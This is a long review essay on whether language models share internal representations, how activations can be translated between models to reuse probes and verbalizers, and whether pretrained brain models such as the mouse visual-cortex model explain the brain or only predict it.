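Models from the same family can have very different activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared several models' activations with those of Llama-3.1-8B on the same text. Similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture and very similar training, and 85% for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. It was only 21% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, even after the researchers fitted a linear projection to align its activations with the smaller model's. Similarity was 0.1% for Qwen3-8B, which comes from a different developer.

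Qwen may represent the same things despite its score. Because a network's coordinates are arbitrary, two networks that start training from different random weights can hold the same information in lists of numbers that look unrelated. A meta-model for one of them needs a translation before it can use the other's activations, and the practical question is how simple that translation can be.

A learned translation between two models' activations can fail even when the models belong to the same family. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map between two Pythia models and used it to insert one model's activations into the other while the second model answered questions that required several steps. The result was negative. This was a demanding test because the second model already had the full prompt, so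 the inserted activations could help only if they carried some of the first model's work on the question.

### Do networks converge on the same representations?

The main reason to expect translation to work is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when one network trains on images and another on text, because both are learning about the same world.

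Researchers can test this by giving two networks the same n items, for example as images to one and as captions to the other. For each item, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists. Unrelated networks would share a fraction k/(n − 1) of these neighbours by chance, which is 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once.

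Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two faults in how researchers had used these scores. Many of the measures that compare all pairs rise with the width of the networks even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle which item in one network goes with which item in the other. This gives a threshold c that shuffled data rarely exceeds, and the corrected version of a score s is

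max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c))

If two networks score 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the corrected score is 0.14. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the measures that compare all pairs, but the overlap between neighbour lists remained.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measures they compared differ in two ways. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it links all the items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that appear in both networks' trees. This overlap also tended to rise as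 models became more capable. When the shared links also had to match in length, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both locally and globally.

Image and language models increasingly represent the same items as neighbours, but the distances between items match much less closely. This is a problem for reusing a meta-model on a different network, because its input is exact vectors rather than lists of neighbours.

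Language models agree with each other more closely. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 of them from five families. For each word t, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word at the current position or later:

v_t = Jᵀu_t

Here u_t is the vector the model uses to score word t at its output, and J is the average effect that a small change at the layer has on the final layer. They then measured whether the angles between pairs of words were similar in different models. On a scale where unrelated models score 0 and a perfect match scores 1, late layers of models from different families averaged 0.78. Much of this agreement comes from the output vectors, which scored 0.64 on their own. Agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled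 off, so models larger than that may not be easier to translate between.

### Translating between language models

If two models arrange words at the same angles, a rotation should be enough to transfer a steering vector between them. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, using pairs of models from different families. A vector that pushes a model towards "dog" should also promote "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared these side effects across about 2,500 other words. At middle layers, the effects of the rotated vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vector. A linear map that could also stretch and skew the space reached 0.85. Rotation therefore accounts for most of what a linear map can transfer. But each of these vectors promotes a single word, so they may be easier to transfer than a vector for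 a trait such as deception.

Linear maps also work between different architectures. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps between every pair of five models, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. When an activation was mapped from one model to another, its nearest match came from the same input in 70% to 97% of cases, and the best pair included Mamba. But there were only 32 candidates to match against, so a map that preserved little more than the topic could have done well. Each map also had up to 4.2 million parameters but only 128 training examples.

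Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, went further and built a shared space that any compatible model can join. Each model m has an encoder E_m, which takes an activation h from a middle layer into the shared space, and a decoder D_m, which brings it back. An activation from model m becomes one for model n by

h_n ≈ D_n(E_m(h_m))

Kim and colleagues trained a shared space on the activations of four small models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3) for the same text. They trained it to reconstruct each model's activations, translate between models, and place activations for the same text close together across models. They then froze everything and added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only linear adapters for it. About 10,000 unlabelled activations were enough to match the same text across models more than 99% of the time.

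Existing tools worked on OLMo without retraining. Probes for nine kinds of text, such as refusals and mathematics, had an average AUC of 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on the four original models. The probe for bias was the weakest, and its AUC fell to 0.853. Kim and colleagues also trained a single SAE on the shared space. When two models processed the same text, about 24 of the 32 active features were the same, whether or not the pair included OLMo.

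Crosscoders serve the same purpose by using one dictionary of features to reconstruct the activations of two or more models. Kim and colleagues note that earlier shared dictionaries often covered a fixed set of models or needed retraining when a new model was added. Their SAE avoids both problems, but some of the overlap between models comes from how the shared space is trained, which pushes activations for the same text together.

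They also sent activations from these models to an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier could tell which of nine kinds of text a description came from 95% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B itself, 88% to 94% for the four original models and 85% for OLMo. A description only has to get the gist right to pass this test. For one passage about cancer, the NLA mentioned prevention trials when it received Qwen2.5-7B's own activation, prostate-cancer imaging when it received SmolLM2's, and a debate about diet when it received OLMo's. Only the subject carried over, although the NLA might have got some of the details wrong even without translation.

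These results also apply only to models that passed a screening test. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama and dropped the candidates that matched text poorly. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and the rest scored 5% or less. So some language models can't join the shared space in this way, and a researcher may not know in advance whether a new one can.

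In another experiment, Kim and colleagues ran the lower half of one model, translated the resulting activations, and had the upper half of a second model finish the computation. The combination chose the same next token as the second model 72% to 88% of the time. When Llama's lower half fed Qwen's upper half, the output identified the model as Qwen. The shared space mostly carried the content of the prompt, while the second model determined the response. This suggests that translation loses what is specific to the first model, which may be exactly what matters to someone auditing it for hidden goals.

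*Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) tests linear maps between the input spaces of language models, including whether they let a speech recogniser built for one model work with another that has never processed audio. It finds that such maps connect models only within the subspaces they were trained on. A map fitted to ordinary text may therefore fail on the unusual activations that an auditor most wants to examine.

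### Image models

Steering vectors from language models can also work in some image models. Murphy and Brostow took Llama's vector for "elephant" minus its vector for "dog", rotated it, and added it to the image activations of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they did this for one side of a picture with a dog on each side, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant on that side only. Across many such pairs of objects and four language models, this worked 92% of the time. But Qwen3-VL had trained on pictures together with text, which could have aligned its image and text representations.

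Image classifiers that had never trained on text are a better test of the hypothesis. A rotated language-model vector multiplied the odds of the intended class by about 20, so some structure is shared. But on the classifiers' logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector. Transfer from classifiers to language models reached 20%. Two thirds of the increase went to closely related classes. The method found no such alignment for image models without an output layer for named classes.

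We therefore shouldn't expect a verbalizer for Llama to describe an image generator's activations unmodified, but the training method does carry over. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, built an activation oracle for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which creates a picture by removing noise in 28 steps. They added a module that compresses the activations for the whole image into 64 vectors, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use those vectors to answer questions about the final picture. Given activations from step 6, it answered more accurately than a model of similar size that looked at the partly finished picture. The researchers needed activations from 500,000 generated images and trained a separate oracle for each of the three steps they studied. They reused Llama's ability to write English, but none of the training from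 earlier oracles. Hinjos and Urcelay likewise reused the method for their protein GLPs, but none of the earlier training.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Most verbalizers begin as copies of the model they explain, which avoids the translation problem and might have other advantages. Li and colleagues tested for such advantages by fine-tuning several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B. Each model received the direction of an SAE feature in place of a token and learned to write the feature's label. Li and colleagues then tested the models on new features and, without further training, on full activations.

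For the table's first column, a language model scored each description by comparing it with the existing label. For the second column, another model used the description to predict how strongly different tokens would match the activation, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. Both scores are multiplied by 100. "Aligned" means that the researchers first fitted a projection from Llama-3.1-8B's activations to the explainer's.

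| Explainer | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target and its close relatives did best, and the 70B model's larger size didn't help. On full activations, explainers whose own activations were unrelated to the target's did worse than looking up the label of the most similar feature. They had learned to translate the directions in their training data but not to use activations in general.

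Li and colleagues call the target's advantage "privileged access". Much of it seems to come from sharing the target's coordinates, since Llama-3-8B did about as well as the target and alignment closed most of the 70B model's gap on features. Another model can sometimes do better than the target. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34 on new features, Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43, and its instruction-tuned version scored 57, presumably because instruction tuning had made it better at writing explanations.

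Copies of the target have another advantage in predicting its behavior. Li and colleagues replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations with activations from another prompt and trained explainers to predict what would happen to its answer. A copy of Qwen was exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. The copy still reached 60% when the researchers trained it without the inserted activation, so most of its lead didn't depend on reading activations. In another test, the explainers received no activations and predicted whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change Qwen's answer. The copy's lead was much larger, at 83% to 58%, probably because it would answer the questions much as the target does.

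A general meta-model would lack that head start. With a good translation for each target network, it could plausibly describe what an activation contains about as well as a specialised one. Predicting what a particular network will do with the activation is harder, because it requires information about the network's later layers, which the activation alone doesn't provide.

### Has anyone trained one meta-model on many networks?

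The closest verbalizer is *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, which uses one language model, usually Qwen3-4B, to answer questions about activations from Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen models. An adapter turns each activation into a series of vectors that this model can process like tokens. The adapter is first trained to let the model reproduce the text that produced the activation. It is then trained together with a small set of weights added to the model to answer questions.

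When Llama-3.1-8B was the verbalizer for its own activations, its answers scored 0.379 for similarity in meaning to the correct ones. On the same activations, Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 and the larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.388. These results differ from Li and colleagues', but the questions were about the text the target had processed, not about what a feature responds to or how the target would behave. A verbalizer's skill with language could therefore make up for a less natural fit.

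An outside verbalizer can also take less compute to train. For a target with 12 billion parameters, one pass through the data took 14 GPU-hours with the 4-billion-parameter verbalizer and 34 with a verbalizer as large as the target. The smaller verbalizer's loss was only slightly higher.

The word "universal" overstates how much the targets share. In the main version, the adapter and the extra weights are trained separately for each target. In another test, the extra weights from one target were reused for the next, and only a new adapter was trained. The score for Llama's activations then fell to 0.346. Qwen3-4B's activations scored 0.347 with weights learned on Llama and 0.344 with weights learned on Qwen. A verbalizer's training in answering questions therefore seems to carry over fairly well. But every layer of every target needs its own adapter, and the default adapter has 241 million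 parameters. Adapters for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would have about 7.7 billion parameters in total, nearly twice as many as the verbalizer.

Kim and colleagues trained their shared space jointly on only four small networks, and it translates activations without explaining them. No published meta-model appears to have been pretrained jointly on many target networks at scale, as POYO+ was on data from 126 mice. Nobody has tested whether training on forty networks instead of four would make a new network easier to explain. This experiment would be easier than its counterpart in neuroscience because hundreds of open models are available and each can process exactly the same text.

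## Have pretrained brain models explained the brain or only predicted it?

Wang and colleagues' mouse model and TRIBE v2 both predict brain activity, but neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone understands vision or language better as a result. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on brain models continuing to improve with more data, as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink each released such a model or began building one in 2026. On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain the brain, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

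Interpretability researchers have the same problem. A meta-model could predict a network's activations almost perfectly without helping its users understand how the network works.

### What would count as an explanation?

A standard example of a good explanation in neuroscience is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's account of the electrical pulse that a neuron fires. Its main equation is

C · dV/dt = I − g_Na · m³h · (V − E_Na) − g_K · n⁴ · (V − E_K) − g_L · (V − E_L)

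V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current an experimenter injects. The other three terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a small leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of a channel type, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The quantities m, h and n track how open the channels are, and each follows its own short equation. Sodium channels open quickly and drive the voltage up, and potassium channels, which open more slowly, then bring it back down.

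In The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses this example to argue that understanding is a kind of compression. Only four quantities change over time (V, m, h and n), so a person can keep the whole model in mind and work out roughly how it will behave. Zador thinks this ability to run a theory in one's head produces the feeling of understanding.

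The equation also predicts the effects of interventions. Pufferfish poison blocks sodium channels, which amounts to setting g_Na to zero, and the equation correctly predicts that the neuron will stop firing. A network trained on voltage recordings from healthy neurons might predict the next millisecond of voltage just as well, but it would have no sodium term to set to zero.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* counts a prediction as a causal explanation if it still holds after someone intervenes, and makes this the central test. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, relieves symptoms by raising dopamine levels, but it can also cause headaches. A model could therefore use patients' headaches to predict whose symptoms will improve. If the patients then take a painkiller, their headaches go away but the improvement stays, so the prediction fails. Even when a model passes such a test, researchers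 still have to measure and manipulate the system's parts to find the mechanism.

Even a short, exact formula may explain nothing. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall a classic example from the philosophy of science. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h and its shadow of length s satisfy

h = s · tan θ

An object's height explains the length of its shadow but not the other way around, even though either can be calculated from the other. Posner and colleagues conclude that a good explanation accounts for as many observations as possible with as few reusable mechanisms as possible.

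A more practical test is whether a model leads to a new hypothesis that an animal experiment later confirms. The advantage is that the experiment can also prove the model wrong. But the hypothesis has to be about a mechanism. An accurate black box can identify the image that will excite a neuron most, and a recording can confirm the choice, without anyone learning why that image excites it.

### Can researchers interpret the model afterwards?

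Serre and Pavlick regard an accurate model as a starting point. They observe that many processes could produce the same data, and that neuroscientists want to find the one the brain uses. More training data makes a network's predictions better, but they see no reason to expect it to lead the network to use the mechanisms that brains acquired through evolution and development. One of their examples is Centaur, a foundation model trained to predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. Centaur beat classical theories of cognition on new participants. Critics then found that it sometimes stayed accurate without any information about the task. It could do this by exploiting patterns in the sequence of choices, which is not how people make decisions.

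Serre and Pavlick's remedy is to analyze the model with the tools of mechanistic interpretability, use the findings to form hypotheses, and test them in people or animals. They suggest starting with steering vectors. If adding one "Spanish" direction makes a language model translate many different words, human concepts may be arranged similarly. In a bilingual person, the difference between the brain's responses to "dog" and "perro" should then resemble the difference between its responses to "good" and "bueno". Brain imaging or electrodes could test this. Serre and Pavlick think such work is useful even if the brain turns out not to use the network's mechanism, because neuroscientists will still have learned something from the experiment.

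In The Transmitter, Mariya Toneva similarly proposes that neuroscientists perturb AI models and gradually change them, as they would a model organism. In one version, "brain-tuning", researchers train a language model further so that its internal representations match brain activity recorded during a natural task.

Zador is less hopeful about interpreting models after they are trained. He mentions a recent project that fitted a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on calcium imaging, and finds it ironic that scientists now need models of their models. Neuroscientists may end up with a model that is as hard to understand as the brain.

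Zador also takes seriously the possibility that this won't matter. The main US science agencies spend over $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts, and the public doesn't pay that much for the beauty of understanding. If black-box models lead to brain stimulation that suppresses seizures, most people will be satisfied. He replies that understanding carries over to distant problems in a way that prediction alone can't. For example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges at particular angles. The idea that the brain builds complex features from simple ones then spread to research on other senses and inspired the convolutional networks used in computer vision.

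The evidence from brain foundation models only partly fits this reply. Wang and colleagues' model generalized from natural videos to artificial patterns without anyone interpreting it. But POYO+, which decoded mouse behaviour well, was nearly useless for identifying which brain region a neuron came from. Zador's examples involve generalizing much further than either of these cases.

Pretrained brain models might have some benefits even without a full mechanistic explanation. The essay in The Transmitter on why neural foundation models work suggests using them to measure how neurological conditions alter the activity of populations of neurons, or how similar that activity is across species. Its author doubts that anyone will find an account of what these models have learned that is as short as using Newton's laws to explain why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. The worry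 is that neuroscientists will end up like the mapmakers in a Jorge Luis Borges story, who made a perfect map that was as large as their empire and taught nobody anything.

Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, propose using large black-box models to guide the construction of smaller models that people can understand. In a circuit model of decision-making with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, for example, a researcher can weaken the inhibition and see how the decision changes. If the same change in an animal has a different effect, the mismatch indicates which part of the model is wrong. A black box might predict the decisions more accurately, but its errors would be much harder to learn from.

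Posner and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that interpreting a model after training explains "the *model*, not the *world*". They cite mixed results from biology. Sparse autoencoders trained on ESM-2, the protein model that Hinjos and Urcelay steered, found features for known concepts such as binding sites. But the circuits researchers found in models of single-cell gene activity reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. Such models also failed to beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of disrupting a gene. Posner and colleagues conclude that developers have to encourage explanatory structure during training, because nobody can extract it later if it isn't there. The gene models show that this structure can be missing, but whether it usually is will depend on the system and the training data.

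### Does an explanation have to include the body?

Neither the mouse model nor TRIBE v2 has a body to control. The essay on neural foundation models suggests that this may be a problem in practice, because how neurons produce movement depends on attention, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's whole life history. Learning all this from recordings could take an impossible amount of data. Park and colleagues go further and require a model to produce behaviour by controlling a body in an environment and responding to sensory input.

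When a brain model controls a simulated body, the body can move realistically even if the model is wrong about the brain. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by connecting the wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly. The worm's neurons received sensory signals from the fly's body, and an artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically, but because worms have no legs, the researchers learned nothing from this about how either animal moves.

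The artificial network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs was flexible enough to make an irrelevant nervous system look like the right one. The same can happen in any model that ends in a trained component, such as Huang and colleagues' decoder. A useful control would be to replace the part under study with something that can't be right, such as a worm's brain, and check whether performance drops.

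### Have neuroscience and machine learning traded places?

The Transmitter's essay on prediction and explanation argues that neuroscience and machine learning have been exchanging goals. Neuroscience used to look for causes, but it now ranks models by how well they predict neural responses, on leaderboards such as Brain-Score, and judges its foundation models in much the same way. Machine learning, which once focused mainly on prediction, now has a research community that traces circuits inside networks. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours following every neuron and its connections.

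The essay expresses doubt that either field will get what it wants from the exchange. Prediction can't replace explanation in neuroscience, and machine learning has adopted methods that already struggled with brains. In the worst case, the number of experiments needed for a complete account of a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. There are 1,024 ways to choose which neurons to silence in a network of ten, and about 10³⁰ in a network of a hundred. Real circuits may be easier, but neuroscientists who turn away from foundation models can't assume that older methods would have worked.

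### A model that predicted orbits without learning gravity

Researchers can check most directly whether a predictive model has found a mechanism when they already know the mechanism. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits that all followed Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The transformer learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately.

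Vafa and colleagues then tested what the transformer relied on when it had to extrapolate. Its extrapolations mostly didn't depend on the quantities that determine motion in Newton's theory, though they would have if it had learned Newtonian mechanics. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and the law changed depending on which part of the data they used. The transformer had learned a collection of rules that each worked in some solar systems.

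This is possible because predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing about force. A single planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse, so its path so far is enough to work out where it will go next. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses the history of astronomy to distinguish prediction from explanation. Johannes Kepler described the shape of the orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained why they have that shape.

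Zador, like Serre and Pavlick, compares pretrained brain models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions using epicycles, circles whose centers move along other circles. According to Zador, Newton's theory barely improved on those predictions, but it gave astronomers one law that also covered tides and falling apples. This account leaves out Kepler, whose ellipses improved predictions considerably. His laws are arguably a better comparison for a good brain model, because they were accurate and short enough to remember but contained no mechanism. So even if someone compressed a brain model into a few equations, those equations might predict the brain's activity without explaining the mechanism that produces it.

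The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without learning the mechanism that produced all of its training data, even when that mechanism is simple. It doesn't rule out that a network could learn the mechanism. *From Kepler to Newton* reports that a transformer the size of GPT-2 still failed with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data, so a shortage of data is probably not the reason. The paper looks for the cause in inductive biases, the assumptions that a model's design and training build in.

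If a model of the mouse brain had learned a similar patchwork of rules, neuroscientists couldn't compare it with the correct law, as Vafa and colleagues did with the transformer, because nobody knows that law. Interpretability researchers don't know the correct rules for Llama either, but they can change Llama's activations and run it again, which exposes a wrong rule much faster than an experiment on a mouse can.

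### Inside the mouse model

The next best check is to compare a model's internal parts with recordings from the animal. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) did this with Wang and colleagues' mouse model in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* They showed the model stripes, lines and dots drifting in eight directions, and recorded the activity of 2,000 units in each of several layers. They then compared these units with neurons that earlier researchers had recorded in the retinas and V1 of mice shown the same kinds of pattern.

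The comparison covers most of the steps from video to prediction. The model's shared core has an encoder, made of ten convolutional layers, and a recurrent module that stores information about earlier frames. The readout and output layers turn the core's features into predictions for individual neurons. Bertram and colleagues thought the encoder might resemble the retina and the recurrent module might resemble the cortex.

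They analysed each layer in three ways:

- A map of the patterns places two patterns close together if the whole population responds to them similarly. Tight clusters mean that the activity reveals which kind of pattern was on the screen.
- A map of the units places two units close together if they respond alike to all the patterns.
- A plot of activity over time follows the whole population from the moment a pattern appears.

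They also calculated four standard measures of similarity to the real neurons. The table gives the average of the four, and higher numbers mean greater similarity.

| Stage of the model | Similarity to retina | Similarity to V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, first layer | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Encoder, eighth layer | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Recurrent module | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Output | 0.34 | 0.48 |

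The encoder was a poor match for the retina. Different patterns overlapped in its first layer's map, while a mouse's retina already separates them clearly. Some encoder units responded most strongly to particular orientations, which is compatible with biology. But a large group responded strongly to every pattern in every direction, and the retina has no such neurons. The cortex has some unselective neurons, but they don't form a group separate from the more selective ones.

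Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues found in *Manifolds and Modules* (2025), an earlier version of the study, that padding at the edges of the image produced the unselective units. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and padding fills in the missing values where a filter extends past the edge. When the researchers sampled only from the middle of the image, the group of unselective units disappeared. So did most of the encoder's change in activity over time, even though its filters can combine up to 12 time steps. They kept the affected units in their main analysis because these units are present whenever the model runs.

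The recurrent module was much more like a brain. Its activity distinguished the patterns better than any other stage's, and its responses to patterns with one dot and three dots partly overlapped, as they do in the mouse. It had no unselective group, and many of its units preferred a particular direction. Over time, the activity for each kind of pattern followed its own bundle of paths, as in the retina and V1. But the bundles were more tangled than the mouse's, and the map of the units lacked V1's smooth arrangement.

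At the readout, the units split into many separate islands. Each island came almost entirely from one feature map (a single filter applied at every position), and its units responded almost identically. In V1, responses change gradually from one neuron to the next, and even the retina's distinct cell types vary more than the model's islands do. The output layer, which mixes the islands, was smooth again and had the overall arrangement closest to V1's. But too many of its units gave only a brief response, which Bertram and colleagues did not find in real V1 neurons.

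They conclude that the readout achieves its accuracy with a large number of specialised features that have no biological counterpart. Some of this follows from the design and is little evidence of what the model learned. Units in one feature map apply the same filter at different positions, so they will respond alike to a pattern that covers the whole screen. But training rewarded only accurate predictions at the output, so nothing discouraged features without a biological counterpart. The finding also affects how to interpret the cell types and brain areas that Wang and colleagues recovered from the readout weights. Those weights contain real information about anatomy, but they describe how to mix features that don't exist in the mouse.

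In the mouse, the paths of activity for different patterns crossed more often than in the model, mostly late in each trial. The extra crossings could be noise in the recordings, but Bertram and colleagues think they are more likely to be real activity that the model misses, because noise should have made the paths ragged from the beginning. Their measure of crossings is new, though, and they say it needs testing on other data. The study also covers only one model and a small set of patterns.

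The 2025 version suggests that neural foundation models may work more like other foundation models than like brains. That is a broad claim to base on one model, but the study helps us decide which simulated experiments to trust. Wang and colleagues used their model to simulate measurements of neurons' preferred orientations, and the results largely agreed with those from live mice. Those measurements depended only on the model's output being right. Silencing some of the model's internal units to find out why a neuron prefers vertical stripes would test padding artefacts and artificial islands.

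Bertram and colleagues suggest adding memory to the early layers, to imitate the connections between cells in the retina, and forcing the readout to use fewer, more mixed features. They acknowledge that a model can predict well without resembling a brain internally, so developers who care only about accuracy have little reason to make these changes.

### Where prediction led to a mechanism

*Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026) shrank a large black-box model of V4, an area in the middle of the macaque's visual system, until it was small enough to understand. V4 neurons respond to colours, textures, curves and "very complicated proto-objects", Benjamin Cowley said in WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*. The team built the large model by alternating between recording from monkeys and training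 the model. It predicted V4 responses about 50% more accurately than the usual approach, which predicts them from the activations of a network trained for another task, such as recognising objects.

Cowley and colleagues then compressed the large model into compact ones with about 5,000 times fewer parameters and equivalent accuracy, which were small enough for them to follow the computation. The compact models for different neurons began with similar filters, and each neuron got its particular preference from a later step that consolidates the filters' outputs. By examining this step in a model neuron that detects dots, they worked out how it detects them. Experimenters can now test in monkeys the resulting hypothesis about the circuit behind dot-detecting neurons in V4. Models of V1 and of a later area involved in recognising objects could also be compressed a great deal.

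The large model was essential to this, because without its accurate predictions there would have been nothing worth compressing. Cowley and colleagues simplified the model after training and still got a mechanism to test. Their approach is close to what Park and colleagues recommend, and it counts against the view that developers must build in explanatory structure from the start.

Work on the retina has gone further in linking a model's parts to real cells. In *From Deep Learning to Mechanistic Understanding in Neuroscience* (2019), Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues studied a three-layer network that predicts how a salamander's retina responds to natural scenes. They chose four known effects to explain. In one, the retina fires when a regular series of flashes stops. For each effect, they calculated how much every type of internal unit contributed to the response, then removed the unimportant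 types, leaving a simple circuit. The circuits agreed with earlier research, and the one for the stopped flashes suggested a new mechanism. Later work by the same group found that the network's internal units closely matched recordings from cells in the middle of the retina, although the training had used only the retina's output cells.

Bertram and colleagues looked for that match in the mouse model's encoder and did not find it. The retina is an easier case because it has a few well-studied layers that a small network can imitate one by one, and the retina researchers studied specific effects instead of everything the retina does. The mouse model has millions of units and has to predict the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in six visual areas.

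Neither the V4 models nor the retinal network is a foundation model, because nobody pretrained them on many animals and then adapted them to new tasks. The closest thing to an explanation from a foundation model so far is probably the wiring study based on Wang and colleagues' model, which found that neurons with similar feature weights are more likely to be connected. This finding about the cortex is short and general, but it doesn't explain what the connections compute. A natural next step would be to compress the mouse model. However, Cowley and colleagues' method produces a small model for each neuron, and 66,000 small models would not be a short account of the visual cortex unless they shared most of their parts. The similar early filters in the V4 models suggest that some parts would be shared.

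## How can a brain model score well and still be wrong?

A model can predict brain activity accurately without working the way the brain does, because models with very different workings can make the same predictions. Tatiana Engel, a computational neuroscientist quoted in Nautilus, points out that studying a model in place of the brain assumes that the two work in much the same way. The score can also mislead, either because the test data resembles the training data too closely, which makes the score too high, or because no one has checked whether a simpler model does as well.

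### Different hidden states, same predictions

Many brain models try to recover a few hidden variables that drive a whole population of neurons. Nobody can record these variables directly, so researchers often test them by co-smoothing. They split the neurons into two groups, work out the hidden variables from the first group, and use them to predict the spikes of the second. The score compares this prediction with guessing each neuron's average firing rate:

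score = (log-likelihood with the model − log-likelihood with the average rate) / (number of spikes × ln 2)

The log-likelihood is the log of the probability of the actual spikes, given the predicted rates, and the score is in bits per spike. Suppose a neuron fires twice in one time bin and not at all in the next. Predicting the average rate of 1 for both bins scores 0, while predicting rates of 1.8 and 0.2 scores 0.85. On a widely used recording of monkeys doing a maze task, good models score about 0.35.

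Adding an unnecessary hidden variable to a model can leave this score unchanged. Suppose a neuron has a 30% chance of firing in each half of a trial, and the brain's state doesn't change between the halves. Model A has one hidden state, with a 30% chance of firing. Model B has a separate state for each half, both with a 30% chance of firing. The two models make the same predictions, so they get the same score, but someone studying model B could wrongly conclude that the brain switches states halfway through.

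In *When predict can also explain*, Dabholkar and Barak (2024) looked for this problem using a simulated brain that cycled through four hidden states, so they knew the right answer. They trained 400 models, with 4 to 15 states each, on its spikes, and all 400 did well on co-smoothing. The better a model scored, the more accurately the true states could be inferred from its own. But many models also had states that corresponded to nothing in the simulation, and their scores barely distinguished them from the other models. One had the correct four-state cycle plus a branch of extra states leading into it.

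Dabholkar and Barak propose a second test, few-shot co-smoothing. They freeze the part of the model that infers the hidden states, then fit a new readout for some extra neurons using only a few trials. In the example above, five trials give model A ten observations of its single state, so its estimate of the firing probability has a typical error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 0.14. Model B splits the same observations between two states, which raises the error to about 0.20. They calculate that with k trials, the expected loss in log-likelihood is about 1/(2k) for a model like A and 1/k for a model like B, so the difference matters with five trials but is negligible with five hundred.

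The test worked in the simulation. Among models with nearly perfect co-smoothing scores, those with fewer unnecessary states did better when the readout was trained on only six trials.

The true hidden variables behind real recordings are unknown, so for the monkey data Dabholkar and Barak compared models with each other. They reasoned that all accurate models should contain the true variables, while superfluous ones should differ from model to model. A model whose variables can all be reconstructed from the other models therefore probably has few superfluous ones. For two leading model designs, few-shot scores agreed with this measure, but ordinary co-smoothing scores did not. Within each design, the models that scored best and worst on this measure had co-smoothing scores within 0.001 of each other.

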